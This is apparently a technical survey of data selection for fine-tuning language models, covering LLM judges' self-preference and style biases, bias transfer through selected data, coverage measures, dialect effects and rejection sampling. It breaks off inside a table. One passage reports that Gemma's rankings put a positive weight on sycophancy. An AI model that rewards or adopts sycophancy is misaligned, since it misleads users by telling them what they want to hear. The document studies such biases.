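The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the possible wins, compared with an average of 54.4% from the other three judges. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7%, compared with an average of 42.1% from the other three. Both families therefore gained 7.6 points when the judge came from the same family, and the average gain across the four families was 6.7 points. No judge rated its own answers, so the study measures preference for text from other models in the judge's family. This preference is likely to matter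 when a developer uses a larger model to filter data from a smaller one in the same family.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used requirements that a program can check, such as writing without commas or passing a code test, so that the results did not depend on opinions about quality. They counted how often the judge wrongly marked a failed requirement as met. They divided the judge's error rate on its own answers by its error rate on answers from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

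On the coding tests, the ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 1.8 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.8 for the largest Qwen 3 model. On the simpler writing instructions, most judges had ratios between 1.0 and 1.5, and few were clearly above 1. GPT-5's high ratio on the coding tests may be partly because strong models make subtler mistakes, which are easier to miss. Its ratio was still between about 5 and 12 when the researchers compared it with one similarly capable model at a time, on tests that both had failed.

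Larger models may not be safer judges, despite what Chen and colleagues found. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested five models on reading questions with known answers. The stronger models were more accurate judges overall, but their accuracy fell much further than the weaker models' when their own answer was wrong. DeepSeek-V3 gave itself a win rate of 73% against the other models, when its true rate was 66%. Cases where the judge's own answer is wrong matter most for data selection, because the judge approves an error that the model already makes.

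### Familiarity, recognition and agreement

Wataoka and colleagues proposed that judges favour text they find probable, whoever wrote it. They tested six open models as judges, grouping pairs of replies by their difference in perplexity and counting how often each judge chose each reply. Most of the judges favoured the more predictable reply, and four did so more strongly than people. For four of the six, it made little difference whether the judge had written one of the replies. Self-preference would then be a by-product, since a model's own text is usually easy for it to predict. The researchers could not get perplexities for GPT-4, which had the highest bias score, but they saw the same tendency in newer Llama models.

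If familiarity is the cause, a model asked to pick good examples is partly picking low-perplexity ones. A developer who uses a model as a judge to avoid the biases of probability scores would then still get some of those biases.

The panel study by Awuni and colleagues, from September 2026, supports this account. Text from the judge's own family had an average log-probability of −0.69 per token (a perplexity of about 2), compared with −1.38 (about 4) for other text. In a statistical model of the verdicts that controlled for quality, style and length, sharing a family with the judge raised an answer's odds of winning by about 35%. Adding how probable the judge found each answer reduced this to about 12%, a 61% drop when the effect is measured in log-odds, as in the study.

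The 61% is a correlation, so familiarity does not necessarily cause that share of the effect. Text could be both easier to predict and better for the same reason. The quality controls make this less likely, and the effect remained when the researchers added human ratings for some of the answers. However, the two raters agreed on only about two-thirds of the items. The probabilities also cover only the first 400 characters of each answer.

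Pombal and colleagues reached a different conclusion with nine open judges. They compared each judge's own answers with other models' answers of similar perplexity, which should remove self-preference if familiarity explains it. Among the most predictable quarter of answers, the self-preference ratio was still 1.48 on the coding tests. It was 1.03 on a set of medical conversations, but the judges had shown little self-preference on those even before the answers were matched for perplexity.

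The researchers then asked each judge whether it had written each answer. On code, the ratio was 1.88 for a judge's own answers when it recognised them and 0.72 when it did not. Mahbub and Feng also found a correlation of 0.63 between recognition and self-preference in cases where the judge's own answer was wrong.

Mahbub and Feng tried to break this link by replacing two words of the judge's own answer with synonyms. This made the judge less likely to recognise the answer, and less likely to choose it when it was wrong. The same changes had much less effect on judges that had written neither answer, so the drop in preference was mostly not due to worse writing.

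In a further test, the judge first paraphrased the other model's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. Recognition and self-preference both went up, even though the paraphrasing should have hidden the authorship almost completely. With no difference in style, the judge seems to have picked the answer it agreed with. If so, disguising the style can't remove self-preference altogether, because a model that believes something false will still rate an answer containing that falsehood as correct.

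Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each choose 20 ingredients for a story from the same 200 ready-made sentences, so that none of the models' own writing was judged. The models then rated their own and one another's choices on a seven-point scale without knowing who had made them. Several rated their own choices higher, but most judges also liked the choices of those models. After the researchers controlled for the quality of the choices and the strictness of each judge, models rated their own choices 0.18 points higher. This difference disappeared when the researchers left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks.

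Labels had a larger effect. The judge scored a set of ingredients 0.43 points higher when the researchers labeled it as the judge's own selection than when they labeled it as another language model's. It made no difference whether the label was true.

Chae and colleagues see this as evidence against the familiarity account, because each model had a recognisable pattern of choices yet did not favour it. But every set used sentences from the same list, so no model's set was in its own wording. If judges respond to how predictable the wording is, self-preference should disappear here.

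The causes remain unsettled, and more than one may be at work. Awuni and colleagues suggest testing familiarity more directly by changing how predictable a text is while holding its quality fixed. A judge that rewards familiar text will also favour predictable writing by others, while one that responds to authorship should give that writing no advantage. If the cause is agreement, the judge will keep selecting text that repeats the model's own mistaken beliefs, whatever its style.

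### Length, formatting and other distractions

Some biases in judges have little to do with who wrote the text. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured twelve of them. They started with pairs of replies in which people had marked one as better. For the style biases, another model added a distracting feature, such as extra length or attractive formatting, to the worse reply and reduced that feature in the better one. For race and gender, the researchers added a statement of the writer's identity to the better reply.

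The table shows the percentage of correct choices that each judge switched to the worse reply after the change. The last two rows are reward models, which are language models trained on preference labels to give each reply a single score.

| Judge | Length | Formatting | Citing an authority | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 22.1 | 3.1 | 12.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5 | 17.6 | 10.6 | 13.7 |
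| o4-mini | 30.5 | 13.7 | 5.6 | 25.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2 | 22.4 | 12.9 | 29.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 15.5 | 20.4 | 3.6 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B reward model | 30.8 | 40.4 | 9.8 | 55.0 |

These rates partly reflect inconsistency rather than bias. Across all twelve tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times. For GPT-3.5 Turbo the counts were 1,087 and 118, which points to a much stronger bias. The judges all date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better.

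The two Llama-based reward models in the table had similar accuracy on the original pairs (83.0% and 80.3%) but differed greatly in their sensitivity to the distractions. A judge's accuracy on ordinary comparisons is therefore a poor indicator of which biases it would have when selecting data.

The order in which a judge sees two answers can affect its verdict even more than their style does. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of comparisons, and in 78.8% when Gemma was the judge. A judge that picked at random would change its verdict half the time, so Gemma was mostly choosing by position.

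### How a judge's bias reaches the trained model

A biased judge may not produce a biased model, because the skew in its choices could be too small or too scattered for the model to learn. In September 2026, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues tested this in *From Constitutions to Control* by adding gender bias to a judge and tracking that bias through selection and training.

The task was to recommend one of two jobs to a person, one held mostly by women in the United States and the other mostly by men. The researchers varied the person's name and pronouns but kept everything else the same. They started with preference labels for pairs of recommendations. When a label favoured the recommendation that went against the stereotype, they reversed it with a probability that they increased from one run to the next. They trained reward models on these labels, used each one to select responses, and fine-tuned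 language models on the selections.

As the researchers reversed more labels, the fine-tuned version of GPT-OSS 20B, an open OpenAI model, made substantially more stereotyped recommendations. The bias also appeared when it recommended films, though the fine-tuning had covered only jobs. Results for Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 14B were similar. A biased scorer can therefore pass on its bias by selecting the training text, even when it writes none of it.

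In a related experiment, the researchers selected training data using a scoring rule with separate weights for liberal and conservative arguments. Changing only those weights, while keeping the same prompts, candidate answers and training procedure, shifted the trained models' political lean, including on topics left out of the training data. Gemma and Qwen moved across a range at least as wide as the range across the existing models tested for comparison.

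Gaebler and colleagues introduced these biases deliberately, but they also found one they had not introduced. To set the starting weights of the scoring rule, they asked each model to rank candidate responses according to the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. The constitution discourages sycophancy, which here means changing an assessment to suit the user's stated opinion. Gemma's rankings nevertheless produced a positive weight for sycophancy, so selecting data based on them would reward it. The weight was close to zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS.

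This comes close to a model selecting its own training data, because the researchers fine-tuned the same model that ranked the responses. However, all of these experiments used only one round of selection, unlike those in which a model rewards its own answers over several rounds.

### Reducing the bias

The obvious remedy is to use judges from other families. Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote among five models from different families and measured how leniently the group judged each member's answers. On the coding tests, GPT-5's ratio fell from 20.2 when it judged alone to 4.2 when the group judged, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's fell from 1.8 to 1.3. On the writing instructions, using the group made no significant difference for any member.

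A vote can't remove mistakes that the judges share. When every model had failed a requirement, the five judges agreed more often than chance would predict on which failures to mark as passes. Each group of judges also included the model whose answers were being judged. A developer can leave that model's family out of the vote, but then the model is no longer selecting its own data. Outside judges may also favor long or heavily formatted answers, as that model does.

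Having a third model reword the candidates can reduce a judge's self-preference. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same lively style before the judge saw them. Self-preference fell from 18.7 points to 7.2 for Llama 3.1 8B without fine-tuning, and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the 70-billion-parameter version. A developer could show the judge the rewritten answers and then train on the originals. But this takes an extra pass over the whole pool, and the rewriting may introduce or hide errors.

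The results from Chae and colleagues suggest that prompts should leave out any mention of who wrote an answer, which is easy to do. But Chae and colleagues did not test whether hiding the author reliably prevents the bias in ordinary use.

Longer reasoning is less promising. When Pombal and colleagues set Claude 4.5 Sonnet's reasoning effort to low, medium or high instead of the default, its accuracy on the writing instructions rose from 84% to 92%, but its self-preference ratio also rose, from about 1.0 to 1.6. GPT-5's ratio did not fall at any setting.

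Developers can also replace an overall rating with a rubric, a list of specific requirements that the judge checks one by one. In the same study, rubrics produced much less self-preference than asking the judge to choose between two answers, but about as much as asking for one overall score. On the medical conversations, the judge showed more self-preference on requirements about communication and emergency referrals than on requirements about accuracy. Rubrics therefore help least with tone and manner, where a model's habits are hardest to check.

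Rubrics were more effective against the gender bias that Gaebler and colleagues had added. When they replaced the ordinary reward models with ones that could use only scores on 89 specific behaviours, the share of stereotyped recommendations changed little, however many labels they reversed. One of the behaviours was treating people differently because of their gender, but its score did not record which gender benefited, so the reward model could penalise unequal treatment but had no direct way to reward the stereotype.

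A rubric also makes some biases visible. The researchers saw that Gemma's rankings put a positive weight on sycophancy, and they replaced it with a penalty. As they increased the penalty, the trained models' ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it. They could make this correction because the rubric had an item for sycophancy. A developer can't adjust the weight on behaviour that the rubric leaves out.

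## Checking what the selected subset leaves out

A perplexity score or a judge's rating describes a single example. If a pool contains 500 sound explanations of compound interest that all score highly, a developer who keeps the top-scoring examples gets all 500 and may lose the few examples about tenancy law. Coverage is how closely the subset as a whole matches the pool's mix of topics, tasks and styles. A developer can measure it before fine-tuning.

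### Measuring coverage

Pandia and colleagues measured coverage in four steps.

1. Run every example through the model before fine-tuning and record its embedding, the list of numbers inside the model at the example's last token. Examples that the model processes in similar ways have similar lists.
2. Sort the embeddings into clusters of similar examples.
3. Work out what share of the pool falls into each cluster (P), and what share of the subset does (Q).
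4. Compute the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of shares.

The divergence compares both P and Q with their average, M:

divergence = ½ × the sum of P ln(P/M) + ½ × the sum of Q ln(Q/M)

Suppose a pool splits 50/30/20 over three clusters and the selected subset splits 80/15/5.

| Cluster | Pool (P) | Subset (Q) | Average (M) | P ln(P/M) | Q ln(Q/M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.650 | −0.131 | 0.166 |
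| Second | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.086 | −0.061 |
| Third | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.094 | −0.046 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.049 | 0.059 |

Half of 0.049 plus half of 0.059 is about 0.054. Identical mixes give 0, and mixes with no cluster in common give ln 2, or about 0.69. The third cluster has lost three-quarters of its share, even though a value of 0.054 may look harmless on this scale.

The result also depends on the number of clusters. With two or three clusters, a subset can match the pool's share of each one and still miss whole topics inside a cluster. Pandia and colleagues therefore averaged the divergence over many cluster counts and ten random starts. But averaging can't fix a weakness in the embeddings. If the model embeds two dialects almost identically, their texts will fall into the same clusters, and a filter that removes one dialect will barely change the divergence.

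### Random selection as a baseline

Random selection is a hard baseline to beat because a large enough random sample has nearly the same mix as the pool. Pandia and colleagues compared random selection with five difficulty scores.

| Score | What it measures | Examples kept |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | How poorly the model predicts the response | Highest |
| Confidence | The average probability of the response over several passes of training | Lowest |
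| Variability | How much that probability changes between passes | Highest |
| Variance of gradients | How much the response's sensitivity to the words of the question changes between passes | Highest |
| Usable information | How much the question helps predict the response, according to two models trained with and without the questions | Lowest |

All of these except perplexity require training on the full dataset first, which largely defeats the purpose of selecting a subset to save computation. For Llama 3 8B on one dataset, confidence took nine times as much computation as perplexity, and usable information took 18 times as much.

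The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on subsets of three multiple-choice datasets, which cover social situations, common sense and reading short narratives. The subsets ranged from 1% to 75% of each dataset. No difficulty score was best on all three datasets. Variability did well on the social questions, and variance of gradients did well on the other two. Random selection was competitive at every subset size and was often the best method.

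It also had the lowest divergence from the pool in every setting. Across methods and subset sizes, higher divergence went with lower accuracy, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90 for the six pairs of model and dataset. These correlations probably overstate the effect of coverage because they combine subsets of very different sizes. A subset with 75% of the examples resembles the pool however it was selected and also gives the model more training data, so size alone could produce a strong correlation.

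The comparisons at a fixed size are better evidence, but selecting at random differs from selecting by difficulty score in more than coverage. For instance, the hardest examples in a pool are more often wrong, and a random sample contains fewer of them. Pandia and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that coverage causes the difference.

### Selecting for coverage

Pandia and colleagues tested coverage more directly by selecting for it and ignoring difficulty. Their method groups the data into as many clusters as the developer wants examples, then takes one example at random from each. To choose 5,000 examples from 50,000, it makes 5,000 clusters.

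This only approximates the pool's mix. Taking one example from each of the three clusters above would give equal thirds and a divergence of about 0.017. With thousands of clusters, common kinds of example should fill more of them, so the subset should match the pool more closely while still including rare kinds.

On the three question-answering datasets, the method did about as well as random selection and came close to full-data accuracy with 25% of the examples. Choosing the highest-perplexity example in each cluster, instead of a random one, did not help and sometimes hurt in small subsets. D² Pruning, an earlier method that balances difficulty and variety, sometimes left the model worse than before fine-tuning. But D3 combined difficulty and variety successfully on instruction data, so difficulty may still be useful in a more varied pool.

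The researchers then used 50,000 examples from the Tülu 3 mixture, which covers many kinds of task. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B on subsets of up to 25% of these examples and tested it on MMLU, on the reasoning problems of BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), and on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. The table shows some of the results. The HumanEval figures are the percentage of problems solved within ten attempts.

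| Selection | BBH, 1% | BBH, 5% | BBH, 25% | HumanEval, 1% | HumanEval, 5% | HumanEval, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest perplexity | 11.5 | 47.2 | 48.3 | 6.5 | 30.3 | 31.4 |
| Highest variability | 7.5 | 49.7 | 47.9 | 14.9 | 31.5 | 30.6 |
| Random | 47.4 | 48.8 | 48.2 | 30.8 | 36.5 | 37.5 |
| One example per cluster | 48.6 | 48.8 | 48.4 | 30.5 | 31.8 | 40.2 |

According to the abstract, the clustering method beat all the others on this mixture, but it came first in 10 of the 15 combinations of test and subset size. On MMLU it beat random selection at every subset size, by 0.2 to 1.4 points. On HumanEval it scored well below random selection with 5% of the data and above it with 25%, though still almost 6 points below training on the full data. Random selection scored 36.5 with 5% of the data, 31.1 with 10% and 36.4 with 15%, so differences of a few points on this test may be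 noise.

The collapse at 1% is too large to be noise. Two models, one trained on the 500 examples with the highest perplexity and the other on the 500 with the highest variability, solved few of the reasoning and programming problems. Both still scored 61.6 on MMLU, close to the full-data model's 62.2, so a developer who checked only this multiple-choice test would have missed the collapse. The models had apparently kept their knowledge but could no longer write out a usable solution.

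### When a score beats random selection

Other researchers have found scores that do better than random selection. In *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025), training on random subsets of 1% to 15% of Alpaca always produced a worse model than training on the full data, while training on subsets chosen by the paper's score produced a better one. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) reports that its method beat the best competing method, from a group that included random selection and IFD, by about 2–3% with Llama 3 8B and 1–2% with Qwen 2.5 7B. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) found a small gain over random selection even when the pool and the target examples came from the same dataset, a setting where random selection should do well.

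These results all come from researchers proposing a new method, and the last two gains are modest. Still, they show that other methods can beat random selection, particularly when much of the pool is poor quality.

The conclusion can also depend on how much data is selected. Li, Hua and colleagues (2024) found this in *SCAR*, using 20,000 programming questions and human-written answers from the Stack Exchange websites. They fine-tuned CodeLlama 7B on subsets of three sizes. The table shows the percentage of HumanEval problems each model solved on a single attempt (Pass@1). The model trained on the full pool solved 32.9%.

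| Selection | 50% of the pool | 25% | 12.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 29.8 | 30.0 | 27.9 |
| Lowest perplexity | 33.3 | 32.3 | 27.4 |
| Superfiltering (highest IFD) | 26.5 | 24.1 | 8.2 |
| Random within clusters | 33.1 | 30.4 | 25.9 |
| SCAR | 33.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 |

The perplexity method here kept the most predictable answers, whereas Pandia and colleagues kept the least predictable. It beat random selection by 3.5 points with half the data but did slightly worse than random with an eighth. Selecting within clusters, which resembles Pandia and colleagues' remedy, also beat random selection with half the data and did worse with an eighth.

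The model trained on Superfiltering's selection scored just 8.2 on Python problems, but on Java, JavaScript and C++ it was only 0.7 to 1.4 points behind the model trained on random examples. Li, Hua and colleagues observed that Superfiltering may give high scores to faulty code, which would explain the low Python score. But faulty training code should have hurt all four languages, so part of the problem may be how the model set out its Python answers.

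The results were different when GPT-3.5 had written the answers. The researchers made a second pool from four equal parts, each produced in a different way. Training on the half with the lowest perplexity gave a HumanEval score of 31.9, against 39.0 for a random half. In a third pool, where GPT-3.5 had produced every answer in the same way, the two methods scored 38.9 and 39.4. Uneven coverage may explain the gap in the second pool. If its four parts differed in perplexity, the filter would have taken too much from some and too little from others, which couldn't happen in the uniform pool.

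### Narrowing the style on purpose

Li, Hua and colleagues designed SCAR to reduce variety in style. They started with questions that people had answered and had GPT-3.5 rewrite each answer without changing its meaning. GPT-3.5 also answered each question from scratch. They then trained a small model to score the from-scratch answer highest, the rewritten one next and the human one lowest, as long as the answers were of adequate quality. The scorer selects answers that are consistent in style, and it favors the style of GPT-3.5.

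SCAR worked well on a mixed pool of 10,000 general examples with answers by GPT-3.5. Llama 3 8B trained on the top 10% won 6.6% of comparisons against a much stronger OpenAI model, compared with 2.4% when trained on a random tenth and 3.6% when trained on the full pool. Choosing the longest answers also gave 6.6%. The gain was much smaller on human-written examples, at 2.7% compared with 2.1% for random selection. Another language model judged all of these comparisons, so its bias toward certain styles could have affected the results, but SCAR also did well on programming problems, where a computer checks the answers.

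Covering many styles may therefore improve a model's test scores less than covering many tasks, but it still matters for bias. A developer who selects for a consistent style will get a model that writes more consistently in that style, even if the subset covers every topic in the pool. The cluster-based measure might not detect this, because the clusters may mostly reflect subject matter. A separate check on style would be sensible, such as comparing the subset's sentence length, formatting and vocabulary with the pool's.

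### Which tasks a score favours

The choice of score also affects which abilities the selected data favours. In Han and Huang's experiments, selecting data with IFD gave better results than DEITA on a set of open-ended requests but worse results on BBH. An average over many tests can hide this difference.

*Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines scores based on influence, an estimate of how much training on one example would help the model predict another. The estimate is high when the two examples would change the model's parameters in the same direction. LESS, an existing method, calculates each candidate's average influence on the sample questions for each target task, then ranks the candidates by their highest average.

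The researchers used LESS to select 10% of a large reasoning dataset for Llama 3 8B, with the same number of sample questions for each of seven tests. They counted how many of the selected examples influenced each test more than any other, and compared the model trained on the selected examples with one trained on random examples.

| Test | Selected examples with most influence on it | Score with LESS | Score with random selection |
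|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 9,304 | 64.7 | 64.9 |
| GSM-Plus (school mathematics) | 6,441 | 44.6 | 43.9 |
| MBPP (programming) | 5,220 | 51.3 | 50.6 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 4,292 | 62.0 | 65.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 2,073 | 24.3 | 24.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 1,247 | 44.7 | 47.8 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 280 | 19.3 | 17.8 |

About a third of the selected examples were chosen for their influence on MMLU, yet the model did no better on MMLU than with random examples. The test with the fewest examples improved the most. The number of examples chosen for each test seems to reflect the scale of its influence scores more than its need for data. Scores were larger for some tests than for others, so comparing them directly favors those tests.

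The researchers' own method, BIDS, puts the scores for each sample question on a common scale by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. It then builds the subset one example at a time, each time adding the candidate whose influence on any single sample question most exceeds the average influence of the examples already selected. This favours examples that supply what the subset currently lacks.

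BIDS beat random selection by an average of 1.2 points with 5% of the data, 1.1 points with 10% and 0.4 points with 15%. LESS beat random selection only at 5%. Balancing the subset seems to help, but a developer has to decide which tasks to balance, and BIDS can't protect an ability that has no sample questions.

If the pool is lopsided, a subset that matches it will be lopsided too, so high coverage doesn't help. In *Stratified Selective Sampling for Instruction Tuning with Dedicated Scoring Strategy*, Mirza, Weber and Küch (2025) tested this with a pool of 366,000 examples, nearly all of which came from two of seven task types. Selecting 25,000 examples by quality or by difficulty mostly kept the imbalance. The selection method DEITA made it worse, even though it skips examples too similar to those already selected.

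A method with a quota for each task type restored the balance, but the model trained on its selection was no better on average than one trained on a random sample. The researchers caution against drawing broad conclusions from this result because they tried only one kind of imbalance. An average over standard tests may also not show the benefit of a few hundred examples of a rare task.

### Dialects and languages

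Filters can remove the writing of some groups of people, as well as some kinds of task. *Aligning the Query Space* (2026), which presents a selection method, lists among its potential risks that selection could favour dominant clusters and take too few examples from minorities. There is good reason to expect such an effect, but most of the evidence is about how models score text, and few of the studies check whether that text is then selected.

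Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, used software to rewrite test questions in the grammar of six varieties of English. The software might turn "She is always studying" into "She always be studying". On science questions, perplexity rose from about 47 in standard American English to 94 in Chicano English, 241 in African American English and 1,196 in Singaporean English. The software uses rare grammatical features more often than speakers do, which may exaggerate the increase.

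If filters treated these questions as they treat responses, one that kept predictable text would tend to remove the dialects, while one that kept high-perplexity text would favour them. GRAPE, which keeps the most probable response to each instruction, would usually keep a standard English answer over the same answer in dialect. The effect of dialect on IFD scores is harder to predict. If the response is in dialect, some of the extra difficulty should cancel out. If only the instruction is in dialect, it may help the model less, which would raise the example's score.

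All of this is inference, because Pan and colleagues measured perplexity and accuracy but did not select any training data. The models did make more mistakes on the rewritten questions. Of the yes-or-no questions a model answered correctly in standard English, it got between 5% and 17% wrong when they were rewritten in African American or Singaporean English. A filter based on the share of failed attempts, like the one in *Vela*, would therefore rate some of the rewritten questions as harder than their standard versions.

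The evidence of removal is more direct for general training text. Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, cite a 2022 study by Gururangan and colleagues, who found that automated quality filters disproportionately labelled writing in non-standard varieties as low quality, which led to its removal from training datasets. A developer who asks a model for "high-quality" text could get a similar result, though those filters were not choosing instruction-tuning examples.

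Judges also treat languages differently. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave seven judge models multiple-choice questions with one correct and one incorrect answer, and varied the language of each. When the question was in English, the judges usually preferred the English answer, so they were more accurate when that answer was correct. When the question was in another language, some judges still preferred English and others preferred the language of the question.

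Familiarity explains only part of this preference. For a multilingual judge, the correlation between an answer's relative perplexity and the judge's preference was only about −0.3 to −0.4, and the answer's language still affected the preference when perplexity was equal. Correcting the judge's scores for perplexity would therefore not remove the bias.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues also tested the judges on comparisons between answers in the same language. The judges were most accurate in European languages and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba, where two of them did little better than guessing. Such a judge would select Yoruba examples almost at random. If it also gave them lower marks than English examples, as earlier studies have found for languages with little training data, a single cut-off for the whole pool would remove a larger share of them than of the English ones. A separate cut-off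 for each language would prevent this loss, but the judge would still be poor at telling good Yoruba examples from bad ones.

The effect of filtering by language has been clearer in models that learn from images and text. *FineVision* (2025) describes a 2024 study by Pouget and colleagues in which keeping only English captions weakened a model's cultural understanding and its performance for under-represented socioeconomic groups, but raised its scores on tests centred on Western content. A simple language rule did the filtering, rather than a model, but the result shows that scores on a standard test can rise even when the filtering makes a model worse for some groups.

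### Social bias after one round of selection

Li, Hua and colleagues used two measures to test directly whether training on a selected subset changes social bias. For the first, the fine-tuned models continued prompts about different occupations, genders, races, religions and political ideologies, and a program rated how positively or negatively each continuation portrayed the group. The score is the gap in ratings between groups, so lower is better. For the second, the models responded to prompts about men and women, and a hate-speech detector counted the toxic responses.

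| Model and pool | Training data | Gap between groups (%) | Toxic responses, prompts about men (%) | Toxic responses, prompts about women (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, human-written | All 10,000 | 1.03 | 0.97 | 1.66 |
| | SCAR's 1,000 | 2.33 | 0.00 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 8B, written by GPT-3.5 | All 10,000 | 1.63 | 0.28 | 1.66 |
| | SCAR's 1,000 | 0.22 | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| OLMo 7B, mixed sources | All 320,000 | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
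| | SCAR's 2,500 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 1.11 |

With human-written data, the gap between groups more than doubled, while toxic responses became rarer. In the other two pools, the gap shrank and toxic responses became more common. Li, Hua and colleagues conclude that SCAR keeps fairness comparable to the full data or better. That seems generous when toxicity rose in two of the three pools, but nearly all of the figures are small and the paper gives no error bars.

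The wider gap with human-written data may have little to do with SCAR. A random sample of 1,000 examples from the same pool produced a gap of 2.42, slightly larger than SCAR's 2.33. The effect could come from using less data, or from chance, but without this comparison a reader might attribute it to the scorer.

| Selection of 1,000 examples | Gap with human-written data (%) | Gap with data written by GPT-3.5 (%) |
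|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.42 | 0.75 |
| SCAR | 2.33 | 0.22 |
| Quality ratings by GPT-3.5 | 2.36 | 0.16 |
| Lowest perplexity | 0.97 | 1.04 |
| Superfiltering | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| Random within clusters | 0.80 | 0.62 |

The ranking of selection methods depends heavily on the data pool. Selecting by quality ratings gave one of the largest gaps with human-written data and the smallest with data written by GPT-3.5. Selecting within clusters gave a smaller gap than random selection in both pools. This fits the idea that coverage protects minorities, but two comparisons without error bars are weak support.

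The gap measure can be zero even when two groups are portrayed differently, because it adds the difference in positive portrayals to the difference in negative ones and then drops the sign of the total. If one group received 5 points more positive portrayals and the difference in negative portrayals was −5 points, the gap would be zero.

These results don't show that selecting data once reliably makes a model more or less socially biased. Gaebler and colleagues did find a clear effect on gender stereotypes, but they had deliberately biased the scorer and tested for that particular bias. A general test of toxicity or sentiment might miss a comparable shift. For example, a developer who suspects that a scorer favours certain answers about women's jobs would learn more by counting those answers in the pool and the subset, then testing the trained model on the same kind of question.

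## Selecting among answers the model wrote itself

When the model being trained writes its own candidate answers, there is no outside mix of topics and styles for the selected subset to match. How much of each kind of task ends up in the training data then depends on how often the model succeeds at it, even if the filter never makes a mistake.

The usual method is rejection sampling, which generates several answers to each question and keeps only those that pass a check. It suits subjects such as school mathematics, where the developer already has the final answers.

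1. Have the model write several solutions to each question, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. Compare the final answer of each solution with the known answer.
3. Discard the solutions that got it wrong.
4. Fine-tune on the rest.
5. Return to step 1 with the new model.

The known answer is an external check because it doesn't depend on the model, but it covers only the last line of a solution. Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* that solutions with bad reasoning sometimes reach the right answer and pass this check. Discarding the failed solutions also wastes information. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) explains that the model never learns why they were bad, so training doesn't directly discourage recurring mistakes.

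### How a perfect check tilts the data

The expected number of correct solutions to a question is the number of attempts times the model's success rate. With eight attempts, a question that the model solves 90% of the time yields 7.2 correct solutions on average, and one that it solves 5% of the time yields 0.4. The chance that all eight attempts at the harder question fail is 0.95⁸, or 66%. The table shows the effect on a pool split equally among four kinds of question.

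| Success rate | Correct solutions expected from 8 attempts | Chance of none | Share of the training set | Share if each question keeps at most one solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7.2 | Almost 0 | 55% | 32% |
| 50% | 4.0 | 0.4% | 30% | 31% |
| 20% | 1.6 | 17% | 12% | 26% |
| 5% | 0.4 | 66% | 3% | 11% |

Keeping at most one solution per question reduces the skew toward easy questions a good deal, but the hardest kind of question still ends up with less than half of its original share. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (2026) gives the general rule that a question's weight in the filtered data is proportional to its weight in the pool times the share of its answers that pass.

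The same thing happens among the solutions to a single question. Suppose a model solves a geometry problem correctly by algebra in 40% of its attempts and by a symmetry argument in 4%. Checking the answers removes mistakes but leaves the model's habits among correct answers unchanged, so the algebraic solutions still outnumber the others by ten to one.

### Tail narrowing over several rounds

Ding and colleagues studied rejection sampling over several rounds with Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B. They varied the number of attempts per question on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The largest gains came in the first round, and progress stopped after the third. By the paper's definition, the first round trains on the solutions that came with the dataset, so much of the improvement may not have come from the model's own answers. With only one or two attempts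 per question, three of the four models ended up worse than they were after the first round.

The researchers then compared a model's correct solutions with the original ones. On MATH, a harder set with five levels of difficulty, the model's data contained a smaller share of hard problems. Its solutions also tended to be shorter and had lower perplexity. This is called tail narrowing, because the rare and difficult examples at the edges of the distribution start to disappear.

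The simplest remedy was to supply the dataset's own solution for any question that the model had failed on every attempt. This improved results across the models and numbers of attempts tested. The improvement may not have come from balance alone, since the added solutions also showed the model how to solve problems it could not yet solve.

In the main experiment, the researchers had the model make extra attempts at every question it solved less than half the time. Some of these attempts came with a hint, which could be the final answer, a full solution, a larger model's comments on a failed attempt, or the opening steps of a solution. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. The first score is an average over three datasets that also supplied training questions, and the second is over three that did not.

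| Method | Total attempts | Questions solved at least once | Score, same datasets | Score, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
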